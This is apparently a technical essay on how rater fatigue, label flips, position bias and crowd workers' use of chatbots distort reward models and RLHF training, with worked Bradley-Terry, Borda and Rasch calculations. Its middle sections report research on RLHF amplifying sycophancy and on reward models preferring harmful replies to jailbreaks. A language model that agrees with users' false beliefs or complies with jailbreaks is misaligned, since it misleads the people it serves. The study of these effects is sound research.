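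The figure for preference labels could be lower, since clicking on a response takes less effort than writing a paragraph, or higher for long technical answers that take many minutes to check. Catching it would be harder in either case. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on a recognisable writing style, similar wording from different workers and unusually fast completion. Clicks contain no writing to examine, so researchers would have to rely mainly on completion time, and honest raters who skim also finish quickly.

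Even a minority of such labels can change the result. Suppose people pick the short answer about necklaces 60% of the time, but a popular chatbot picks it only 20% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the short answer gets only 48% of all labels and loses its majority. Voting gives little protection when raters consult the same chatbot. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of using it and it gives them all the same answer, at least two will use it on 22% of pairs, and its answer will win the vote on those pairs.

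Agreement checks may make matters worse, because a vendor that keeps the raters who agree most with its trusted staff could tend to keep those who let a language model do the work. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave 165 crowd workers text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Language models agreed with the papers' human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. These tasks had written coding rules, and the same pattern might not hold for preferences.

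## How do rater effects get into a reward model?

A reward model is given only the prompt and the response. It isn't told who labelled the pair of responses, how long that person had been working or which response was on the left. If a rater effect leaves a pattern in the labels, training can only link the pattern to the text of the prompt and responses, or treat it as chance.

Three small calculations show what can follow. They assume an ideal reward model, which has unlimited labels for a pair and matches them exactly. If a share p of the labels favours response A over response B, the Bradley-Terry formula turned round gives

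score difference = log(p / (1 − p))

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose raters misclick or lose concentration on a fraction e of pairs and record the opposite of what they prefer, whatever the responses contain. A label for A then comes either from someone who preferred A and recorded it correctly or from someone who preferred B and didn't:

observed share for A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

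If raters prefer A 80% of the time and 10% of labels flip, A gets 74% of the labels. A still scores higher, but its lead falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Collecting more labels makes the 74% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 80%.

Flips shrink strong preferences the most. If raters would choose A 98% of the time, the same 10% of flips cuts A's lead in reward from 3.89 to 2.03. No lead can exceed log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, however one-sided the preference, so a disastrous response scores only moderately worse than a good one.

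*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise by drawing 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free answer. The scaling trend it had found with perfect labels also held with these noisy ones, though less tightly. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels need more comparisons before the noise averages out.

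### A small push in one direction

Now suppose two responses are equally good, but one is more comforting. A fifth of the labels come from raters in a state that raises the comforting response's share by 15 points. Over all the labels its share rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, and it gains a lead of

log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use these numbers to illustrate their untested hypothesis about strained raters, but the arithmetic is the same for any cause. It takes about 1,100 independent labels to tell a 53% share from an even split, so nobody would notice the bias by looking at a few dozen pairs. A reward model can still learn the bias if it recurs across thousands of pairs that each contain one comforting response.

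Training the language model then magnifies this effect. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a reward lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. A model that wrote the two responses equally often before training would write the comforting one 77% of the time after it. Halving β squares the multiplier, to about 11.

Majority voting strengthens this kind of push, just as it strengthens a shared position effect. With three raters per pair, the 53% rises to 54.5%, the lead to 0.18 and the multiplier to about 6.

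These figures assume that the reward model learns a rater effect at its true size, but it may exaggerate the effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a reward model's training data and found that people tended to prefer responses with more structure and more jargon. The paper warns that even a modest link of this kind in the labels can become much stronger in the model's scores.

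### A minority with strong preferences

In the third case, raters judge in two different states. Fresh raters supply 75% of the labels and favour a thorough response A by 0.3 points. Exhausted raters supply the other 25% and favour a short response B by 2 points. The reward model learns from the labels as a whole:

share for A = 0.75 × σ(0.3) + 0.25 × σ(−2) = 0.75 × 0.574 + 0.25 × 0.119 = 0.461

A is preferred in 46% of the labels, so it ends up 0.16 points behind B. A developer who wanted fresh raters' judgment gets the opposite ranking, even though fresh raters supplied three-quarters of the data.

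The exhausted minority outweighs the fresh majority here because the majority only slightly prefers A. However strongly exhausted raters prefer B, they can at most choose it every time, which limits their influence. If fresh raters favoured A by more than 0.7 points, they would choose it more than two-thirds of the time, and A would keep over half of the labels whatever the exhausted raters chose.

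The result also depends on how consistently raters choose. If everyone always picked the response they favoured, however slightly, A would get 75% of the labels and lead by 1.1 points. A minority with strong preferences can outweigh a nearly indifferent majority because raters choose partly at random when they see little difference between the responses.

### When can a rater effect change the order?

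Random flips left the order alone because they had nothing to do with the text. Exhaustion reversed it because it acted on something in the text, the length of the response. In general, a rater effect changes the direction of the scores only if it varies with the text or acts differently on different texts. (The exception is a fault that reverses more than half of all labels, which turns every preference round.)

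Raters' tendency to favour the response on the left doesn't meet this condition if the platform shuffles the positions. In the necklace example, it then only lowers the short response's lead from 0.4 to 0.37. But if the platform always puts one language model's responses on the left, the effect varies with the text, because each model has its own style. The reward model then learns to score that model's style higher because of where its responses appeared.

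Exaggeration is harmless for a similar reason. Some raters say "much better" where others would say "slightly better", which changes every label they give without favouring either response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and shifted the grades systematically to imitate such raters. The models' accuracy on two standard tests hardly changed.

An effect that varies only with the prompt is a harder case. If night-shift raters label all the medical questions, any extra strictness cancels out as usual, but extra carelessness shrinks the score differences on those questions. That can change how the reward model ranks responses when it has to balance one kind of quality against another, as in the earlier example where hurried raters made accuracy count for less than formatting.

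Careless labelling can even change how a reward model ranks responses to a single prompt. Suppose response A is 2 points better than response C, and response B is 1 point better than C. Alert raters compare B with C, and B wins 73% of the time. Careless raters compare A with C and flip 40% of their labels, so A wins 58% of the time instead of 88%. A reward model trained on these two comparisons scores A 0.3 points above C and B 1 point above C, so it wrongly ranks B above A. The flips were random, but they changed the order because they were more common on one pair than on the other.

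*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the scores that Bradley-Terry training targets can be wrong even with unlimited labels. Those scores depend on which responses raters compared as well as on what raters value. Nobody can detect the error from the labels alone, because many incompatible sets of scores fit the same data if attention can vary.

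### From a tilt in the scores to a habit in the model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a tilt in the scores makes a trait more common in a trained language model. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false, but their mathematics applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks. For a light push from training, it gives

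change in the trait's share ≈ share × (1 − share) × gap / β

where the share is how often the starting model shows the trait, and the gap is how much higher responses with the trait score on average. A trait that the starting model almost never shows, or almost always shows, therefore changes little. If 30% of a model's responses are comforting and each scores 0.12 points higher than the rest, training with β at 0.1 raises their share to 59% (by the exact formula, since this push isn't light). If only 1% are comforting, the share rises to about 3%.

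The gap can come only from pairs where one response has the trait and the other lacks it. So a developer who wants to know whether tired raters will make a model more comforting can ignore pairs where both responses are comforting or neither is.

The gap can be negative even if the comforting response wins most of those pairs. Suppose it wins 55% of the labels on nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% on the tenth, where it comforts someone who needed an ambulance. Each of the nine wins is worth 0.2 points and the loss is worth −3.9, so the average is −0.2. Counting the pairs won would wrongly suggest that raters were pushing the model toward comfort, when they were pushing it slightly the other way.

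To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several responses to each question. Picking from more responses increased agreement with the mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

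This is good evidence that the direction of a tilt predicts the direction of the change in behaviour. The experiment started from finished reward models and did not trace their scores back to individual raters, so we can't learn from it where the tilt came from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may cause it because they find agreement kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the tilt should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as when chat products ask users which answer they like. They leave this as a conjecture, but a developer could test it by having the user and an independent rater label the same pairs.

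### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for everything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the rater's mood and the question the rater was answering. The paper also mentions the day of the week and the month, so the term covers both occasion effects and drift.

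Bradley-Terry training provably combines labels from different hidden contexts, such as rater states, by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen response. Whatever mixture of rater states produced the labels, the reward model ranks responses by this average win rate.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

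1. Training stops improving the scores only when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that response's score would improve the fit.
2. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival.
3. The response with the higher actual average must therefore have the higher score.

An invented example shows how a rater's state can affect the reward model through this rule. Raters compare three responses to the necklace question: the long answer, the short answer and the single word "Silver". Fresh raters supply 60% of the labels and rank the responses, from best to worst, long, short, one word. Tired raters supply the other 40% and rank them short, one word, long. To keep the arithmetic simple, all raters always choose according to their ranking.

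| | Wins against long | Wins against short | Wins against one word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| One word | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer wins both of its comparisons, but the reward model ranks the short answer first because the short answer has the higher average. Its fitted score is 0.3 points above the long answer's, so the reward model predicts that the short answer beats the long one 58% of the time, although it did so in only 40% of the labels.

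A developer could get the opposite ranking from the same raters by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this common step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win. The long answer wins two, the short answer one and the single word none. The vote restores the fresh raters' ranking here only because they are in the majority. If tired raters supplied 60% of the labels, the vote would produce their ranking instead.

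The ranking also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without the one-word answer, only the long and short answers would be compared, and the long one would rank first. Near-copies of a response can change the ranking too, a related weakness that Halpern and colleagues discuss. If the developer added three paraphrases of the long answer, each judged exactly like the original, the original's average would be 54% and the short answer's 52%. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the effect of tired raters on the ranking can depend on which responses the developer happened to sample.

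Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the fresh raters wanted to protect the long answer, they could claim to prefer the single word to the short answer. The short answer would then win only 40% of its comparisons with the single word, and its average would fall to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to create this incentive.

The Borda result assumes an ideal case, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for every response, whereas a real reward model infers most scores from similar texts. Still, the result agrees with the three calculations. Random flips turn each average win rate w into (1 − 2e)w + e, which leaves the order unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response, the reward model normally ranks responses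 by their average worth to raters. When the noise differs between responses, this guarantee no longer holds. They prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are.

### A reward model trained on two questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effects of hidden context using real preference labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The dataset has two sets of labels. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one set and the less harmful response in the other. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which question a rater was answering.

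The researchers trained one reward model on each collection and a third on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied with the jailbreak.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
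|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

A reward model's preference for harmful responses rose from 4% to 25% when raters' judgements of harmlessness were replaced with a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. This is one of the clearest measured cases of a labelling condition changing a reward model, though the two collections also contain different conversations, which may explain some of the difference. The change is far larger than tiredness or a new screen layout would normally cause, since raters knew they were applying a different standard. The model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses, so the mixed model wasn't simply worse.

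### Training on deliberately reversed labels

Nobody can remove all the rater effects from a dataset to measure their influence, but it is easy to add label errors. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random, and left the test labels unchanged. He started from two language models, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, and repeated each run with several random seeds.

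The main measure was the margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16% of labels are reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen response scores higher, fell much more slowly. These are the smaller model's results:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which it disagreed with the undamaged model |
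|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Under the formula for random flips, accuracy barely changes because flips shrink the differences between scores but leave their order unchanged, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large loss of margin. That loss matters because it weakens the reward model's influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

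The formula predicts that, with an ideal fit, the margin halves by the time 25% of labels are reversed, or earlier if many preferences are strong. The larger model, however, kept half its margin until 33%. Real reward models learn from one label per pair and may be overconfident or underconfident, so their margins needn't match the true shares. Wu suggests that companies' much larger reward models may tolerate more damage, or may learn subtler shortcuts that hide it.

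When half of the labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about quality, but the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu compares this with 0.16 for the model trained without reversed labels, but that figure is an ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation with length rose from 0.16 with no labels reversed to 0.29 with 30% reversed, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores were all close to zero. Random damage therefore isn't perfectly neutral in practice, because other influences on the scores become more visible as the signal from raters weakens.

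*Beyond Binary Preferences* found a similarly gradual decline when it replaced labels with random ones, about half of which are still correct by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning, which suggests that safety preferences are clearer.

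### Are mistakes on close pairs the most harmful?

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those on the pairs with the largest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with the version trained without reversed labels on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Real mistakes probably concentrate on close pairs, where raters repeat their own choices less often, so they would do more damage than random reversals.

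The result is also surprising, because errors on obvious pairs should do more harm. In an ideal fit, reversing a preference that splits 52 to 48 changes the score difference by only 0.16, while reversing one that splits 95 to 5 changes it by 5.9. Wu writes that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. That is true of correct labels, because training makes larger corrections when the model is unsure. But the corrections are even larger when a label contradicts a confident prediction, as a reversed label on an obvious pair would.

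The finding held for both models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both were trained on the same dataset, and the result may depend on how the pairs were sorted into close and obvious. Repeating the test with margins based on several raters' votes, instead of a model's scores, would show whether the finding holds for pairs that people find difficult.

### Choosing responses with a damaged reward model

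A smaller margin matters only if it leads to worse responses. To test whether it does, Wu had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged reward model then selected the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. The undamaged reward model scored the selected responses.

Selection helped less as the damage to the labels increased. With undamaged labels, the chosen response scored 0.335 points higher than one picked at random. With half of the labels reversed, the gain was about zero. The top score from every model trained on damaged labels still rose as the number of responses increased. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of two. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would therefore see steady progress even when selection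 gave no gain.

The grading favours the undamaged model, since the judge is that model or a close relative. The judge also learned from the original human labels, so it shares any rater effects they contain. The experiment measures how much the added flips hurt compared with the unmodified HH-RLHF, not how far HH-RLHF is from what people really want. Wu also didn't run full reinforcement learning, where a language model can keep searching for text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

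### What random flips leave out

Estimates of how much noise HH-RLHF already contains vary widely. Wu puts it at 10% to 15%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%, based on the labels its method flags as suspect. If 39% of labels had flipped at random, no reward model could predict more than 61% of them. Wu's undamaged model scored about 67%, judging by how far accuracy fell before it reached chance. Some of the flagged labels must therefore be correct, or wrong in a way the text predicts.

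The second possibility is the important one for rater effects. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated such errors in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They used the random-flip formula but let e depend on features such as response length, and reversed the label wherever e exceeded a threshold. They then trained a small language model by DPO and tested it on clean labels.

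| Labels reversed | Accuracy on HH-Golden | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 68% |
| 10% | 94% | 62% |
| 20% | 84% | 59% |
| 30% | 73% | 55% |
| 40% | 59% | 52% |

On HH-Golden, a dataset in which one response in each pair is nearly always recognisably better, accuracy fell by about as many percentage points as the percentage of labels reversed. We would expect this if the model learned the reversals as preferences. When errors depend on the text, a model can learn which pairs they affect and reproduce them on new pairs of the same kind, which it can't do with random errors because they have no pattern to learn. Runs with random flips on the same data would make the comparison exact. The UltraFeedback figures should be read cautiously because the undamaged model trained on a larger set of pairs than the others.

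Methods that cope with random flips may therefore fail on real rater effects. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made a simulated teacher's errors depend on features of the behaviour it was comparing. The performance of a leading noise-resistant method dropped sharply in some settings, and a method with no special protection against noise beat it in most. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots, so the results may not carry over to language models.

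Wu also knew that his test labels were free of the damage he had added. Developers usually lack this advantage, because in an ordinary project the same raters supply both the training labels and the test labels. If tired raters prefer short responses in both sets, a reward model that learns to favour short responses predicts the test labels better, so the rater effect raises its measured accuracy. Random flips can't raise accuracy this way, because no model can predict them.

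They also don't measure how large real rater effects are. Reversing 16% of the labels halves one model's margin, but a shift of only 3 points in certain pairs can change what a language model writes. The closest evidence from real labelling conditions is Kern and colleagues' experiment, in which classifiers trained on labels from different screen designs made partly different predictions.

### Confident scores on disputed pairs

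Ideally, a reward model would show uncertainty where raters disagree, giving two responses equal scores if half of the raters prefer each. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then measured the absolute difference between each model's scores for the two responses in 500 new pairs from each dataset.

Reward models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

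Majority voting is part of the reason, because it removes the disagreement before training starts. But training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered a Bradley-Terry model's confidence across the board without teaching it which pairs were disputed. The model's average confidence in its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties.

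Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small gap between two responses' scores as a warning that raters would disagree. With all the ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, this method ranked a seriously disputed pair above an agreed one 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because a reward model scores each response by features that usually win. If detailed answers win on most prompts, a 356-word answer about necklaces gets a high score even though raters split over that kind of answer.

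The same applies when the disagreement comes from labelling conditions. If fresh raters prefer the long answer and tired raters the short one, the reward model may still favour one answer by a wide margin, and the developer can't tell from the score that the result depended on how tired the raters were.

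## Can rater effects be subtracted after the labels are collected?

Exam boards face a similar problem when different people mark different essays. They can estimate how strict each marker is and adjust the marks, and several researchers have now tried this with ratings of AI outputs. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. It gives the odds that a rater awards a score of k instead of the next score down:

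log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the item, which here means a question on the rating form. High scores for accuracy may be harder to earn than high scores for clarity.
- α is the rater's strictness.
- τ_k is the threshold for score k, or how much it takes to move up from k − 1.

All the terms are in the same units as reward scores, so a total of 1 means that a rater choosing between two neighbouring scores has a 73% chance of giving the higher one.

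Suppose two raters pass or fail each response they judge, with δ and the single threshold set to zero. Response A has a quality of 1, and responses B and C have a quality of 0. The strict rater has a strictness of 1 and the lenient rater −1. Only the strict rater judges A, only the lenient rater judges B, and both judge C.

| Chance of a pass | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | – |
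| Response B | – | 73% |
| Response C | 27% | 73% |

B seems better than A, with a pass rate of 73% against 50%, or log-odds of 1 against 0. But a lenient rater judged B and a strict rater judged A. On response C, which both judged, their log-odds are 1 and −1, a difference of 2 points on the same text. Subtracting those 2 points from B's score puts it at −1 on the strict rater's scale, so A's true lead is one point. In practice, one pass or fail is weak evidence about a rater, so the fitting software estimates all the terms together from many responses that the raters have in common.

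### What cancels within a pair?

Most preference labels don't need this correction, because one rater compares both responses. Let q be a response's quality, t the rater's taste for its style, and b the pull of the left side of the screen. With response A on the left, the rater's impressions are

A: q_A − α + t_A + b

B: q_B − α + t_B

A − B: (q_A − q_B) + (t_A − t_B) + b

The rater's strictness still cancels, but their taste cancels only if they like both responses' styles equally. The position effect always remains, because only one response can be on the left.

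If a developer builds a pair from two raters' scores, strictness affects the difference again, adding a term equal to the second rater's strictness minus the first's. In the example above, the strict rater's impression of A is 1 − 1 = 0 and the lenient rater's impression of B is 0 + 1 = 1. The resulting preference label marks B as the winner, although both raters would have preferred A.

### A ranking of summarisers that changed

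*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings from an early OpenAI experiment on summarising news. Fifteen trained raters used a scale from 1 to 7 to answer four questions about summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. The paper also gave each rater separate thresholds, to allow for raters who rarely score outside the middle of the scale.

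T5 had the highest raw average score among the language models. After the adjustment for rater effects, the top two were models trained on human feedback, which ranked above T5 and summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that some sources had looked good because their raters were lenient, while unusually strict raters had scored one of the two models trained on human feedback.

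Strictness alone probably doesn't explain such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater should have lowered all 19 averages about equally, as in the emoji study. The fitting procedure may have contributed. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a version with a term for the source. Each fit needs its own zero point for quality and strictness, and the paper doesn't describe aligning the 19 zero points, so some of the new ranking could depend on where each one was set. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

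A sound fit also leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowd workers rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Even after the model accounted for strictness, thresholds and the quality of each summary, individual ratings typically differed from its predictions by about 0.9 points.

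The choice of people also mattered after the correction. Cong and colleagues compared the human estimates of quality with estimates from a panel of AI judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 when they used all eight people and 0.69 when they used only the experts. If the crowd workers had differed from the experts only in strictness, adding them should have made the human estimates more precise. They must have differed in accuracy or taste as well. (The AI judges are only a point of comparison, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the experts were right.)

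### Strict about speed, lenient about failures

Describing each rater by a single level of strictness may be too simple. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, using a form with nine groups of questions. Reviewer A worked throughout, while Reviewer B joined in May and scored roughly half of each later batch.

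Reviewer B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches. Because B arrived while the agent was improving, B's lower scores offset the improvement in the raw average, which rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewer. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, which is good evidence that the adjustment didn't create the improvement.

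The gap between the reviewers depended heavily on the question. It was 1.40 standard deviations for the agent's response delays and only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would leave the scores for delays about 0.6 too low and make the scores for structure almost 0.7 too high. But B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. The reviewers mostly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

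Estimating a gap for each group of questions solves this problem, but others remain. The overall gap between A and B also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, which is more variation than chance would explain. If both reviewers had become more generous together, their scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. The mix of applicants also changed during the study. With only two main reviewers, the size of these gaps can't be used to predict the gaps in other projects.

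The same pattern appears when AI models do the rating. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about hateful comments, and placed the models on a scale built from the answers of 11,143 people. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's answers differed significantly from what its overall strictness would predict. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

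When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly stricter, and one model's odds of giving a higher score fell by almost half.

The Rasch thresholds can also reveal a broken scale. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (an alpha of 0.76), so a check on agreement alone would have missed the fault. But the estimated thresholds were out of order, which means "strongly agree" didn't consistently require more hatefulness than "agree". People had trouble with some of the scales too, and the dataset's creators had to merge the five answers about genocide into two. Subtracting each rater's strictness can't fix answer options that don't form a scale.

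### Strictness that depends on the previous item

The usual model also assumes that the order of the work makes no difference. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, drop that assumption. In simplified form, their model is

present strictness = usual strictness + ρ × (quality of the previous item) + deviation

The deviation is specific to one rater and one item. A rater with a positive ρ is stricter after rating something good, which is a contrast effect, and a negative ρ means assimilation. Raters in the model can also become better or worse at telling items apart as they rate more.

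Mignemi and colleagues tested it on 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. People separated good odours from bad ones about 28% more sharply by the eighth or ninth odour than at the first, which suggests practice rather than fatigue. The evidence for carry-over was weak. Some people had large estimates of ρ, but their plausible ranges included zero, as we might expect from ten odours each.

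Comparing how well the models fit is more informative. On the researchers' measure, where lower is better, a model with neither sequence effects nor individual reactions to particular odours scored 11,159. Adding terms for particular odours, including each rater's own bias towards each one, lowered this to 9,660. Then also adding sequence effects lowered it only to 9,646. In this dataset, each person's reaction to each odour mattered far more than what they had smelled just before. Reactions to odours are especially personal, so the balance could differ for chatbot responses.

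### Training losses that allow for flipped labels

Misclicks and lapses of attention call for a different correction. *Robust DPO*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of recording the opposite of the true preference. In place of the ordinary training loss it uses

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L_recorded − ε × L_reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

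L_recorded is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded, and L_reversed is the ordinary loss for the opposite label. If the better response scores one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With ε at 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. The average corrected loss for nine correct labels and one flipped label is then 0.31, the same as the average ordinary loss for ten correct labels.

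The same idea works on shares. In the earlier example, where 10% of labels flipped, it turns the observed 74% back into the true share:

(0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 80%

The division also multiplies sampling error by 1.25 when 10% of labels flip and by 5 when 40% do. At 40%, the corrected share needs about 25 times as many labels to be as precise as an uncorrected one. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

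A developer also has to know ε, which can't be read directly from repeat items. Raters in the three-day test made the same choice on 68% of repeat items. That rate is equally consistent with a typical lead of 1.4 points and no flips, or a typical lead of 1.9 points and 10% of labels flipped. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some inconsistency, so treating every changed answer as a flip would correct for that inconsistency twice.

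A uniform correction can make matters worse when the flip rate differs between pairs. In the earlier example, careless raters compare A with C and flip 40% of their labels, while alert raters compare B with C and flip none. If each group supplies half the labels, the average flip rate is 20%.

| Lead over response C | True | Without correction | With a 20% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
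| Response B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A should rank above B, but B leads by 0.7 points before the correction and by 1.5 points after it. The formula adjusts the careless raters' labels too little and changes labels that were already right.

The correction also strengthens systematic shifts, because it moves every share further from 50%, whatever caused the difference. In the earlier example, tired raters raised a comforting response's share from 50% to 53%. A 10% correction raises that to almost 54%. With β at 0.1, the language model's odds of writing the response are then multiplied by 4.5 instead of 3.3.

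Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of responses. Their method predicts the rate from the responses' length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model's implied scores are. It alternates between improving these predictions and training the model. If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training can reverse the recorded label.

The method corrects for carelessness that grows with length, but not for a preference for short answers. It uses the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between their lengths, but not which one is longer. It therefore has to assume that, other things being equal, raters wrongly choose the longer response as often as the shorter one. Tired raters who favour short responses violate this assumption because their errors go in one direction.

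*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own reliability. With as many reliabilities as labels, almost any set of scores could fit the data, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and penalise exceptions. This is a sensible way to find scattered mistakes, but if most raters skim and reward the same superficial feature, their labels will agree with each other and a careful rater's label will look unreliable.

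### A separate term for each rater

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how far to trust each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater k a separate rationality coefficient, a_k:

P(rater k picks A) = σ(a_k × (r_A − r_B))

As before, the coefficient is high for careful raters, but it can also be negative for a rater who has misread the instructions and picks the worse response. The signs can't be determined from the data alone, because reversing the sign of every rater's coefficient and every response's score leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to assume that most raters are trying to pick the better response. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes a similar approach and also reports how uncertain each rater's estimated quality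 is.

This formula assumes that all raters share one ranking and differ only in how reliably they follow it. A thoughtful rater who likes long answers would receive a low or negative a_k if most other raters like short ones. The method would then discount or reverse that rater's labels because of a difference in taste. Avoiding this requires an extra term for each taste, such as a rater-specific weight on length, and enough labels from each rater to estimate it.

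Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is, and the slope captures how much of the scale they use. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj pulls each one towards the average rater's. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

(variance between raters) / (variance between raters + error variance of this estimate)

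If the two variances are equal, for example, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

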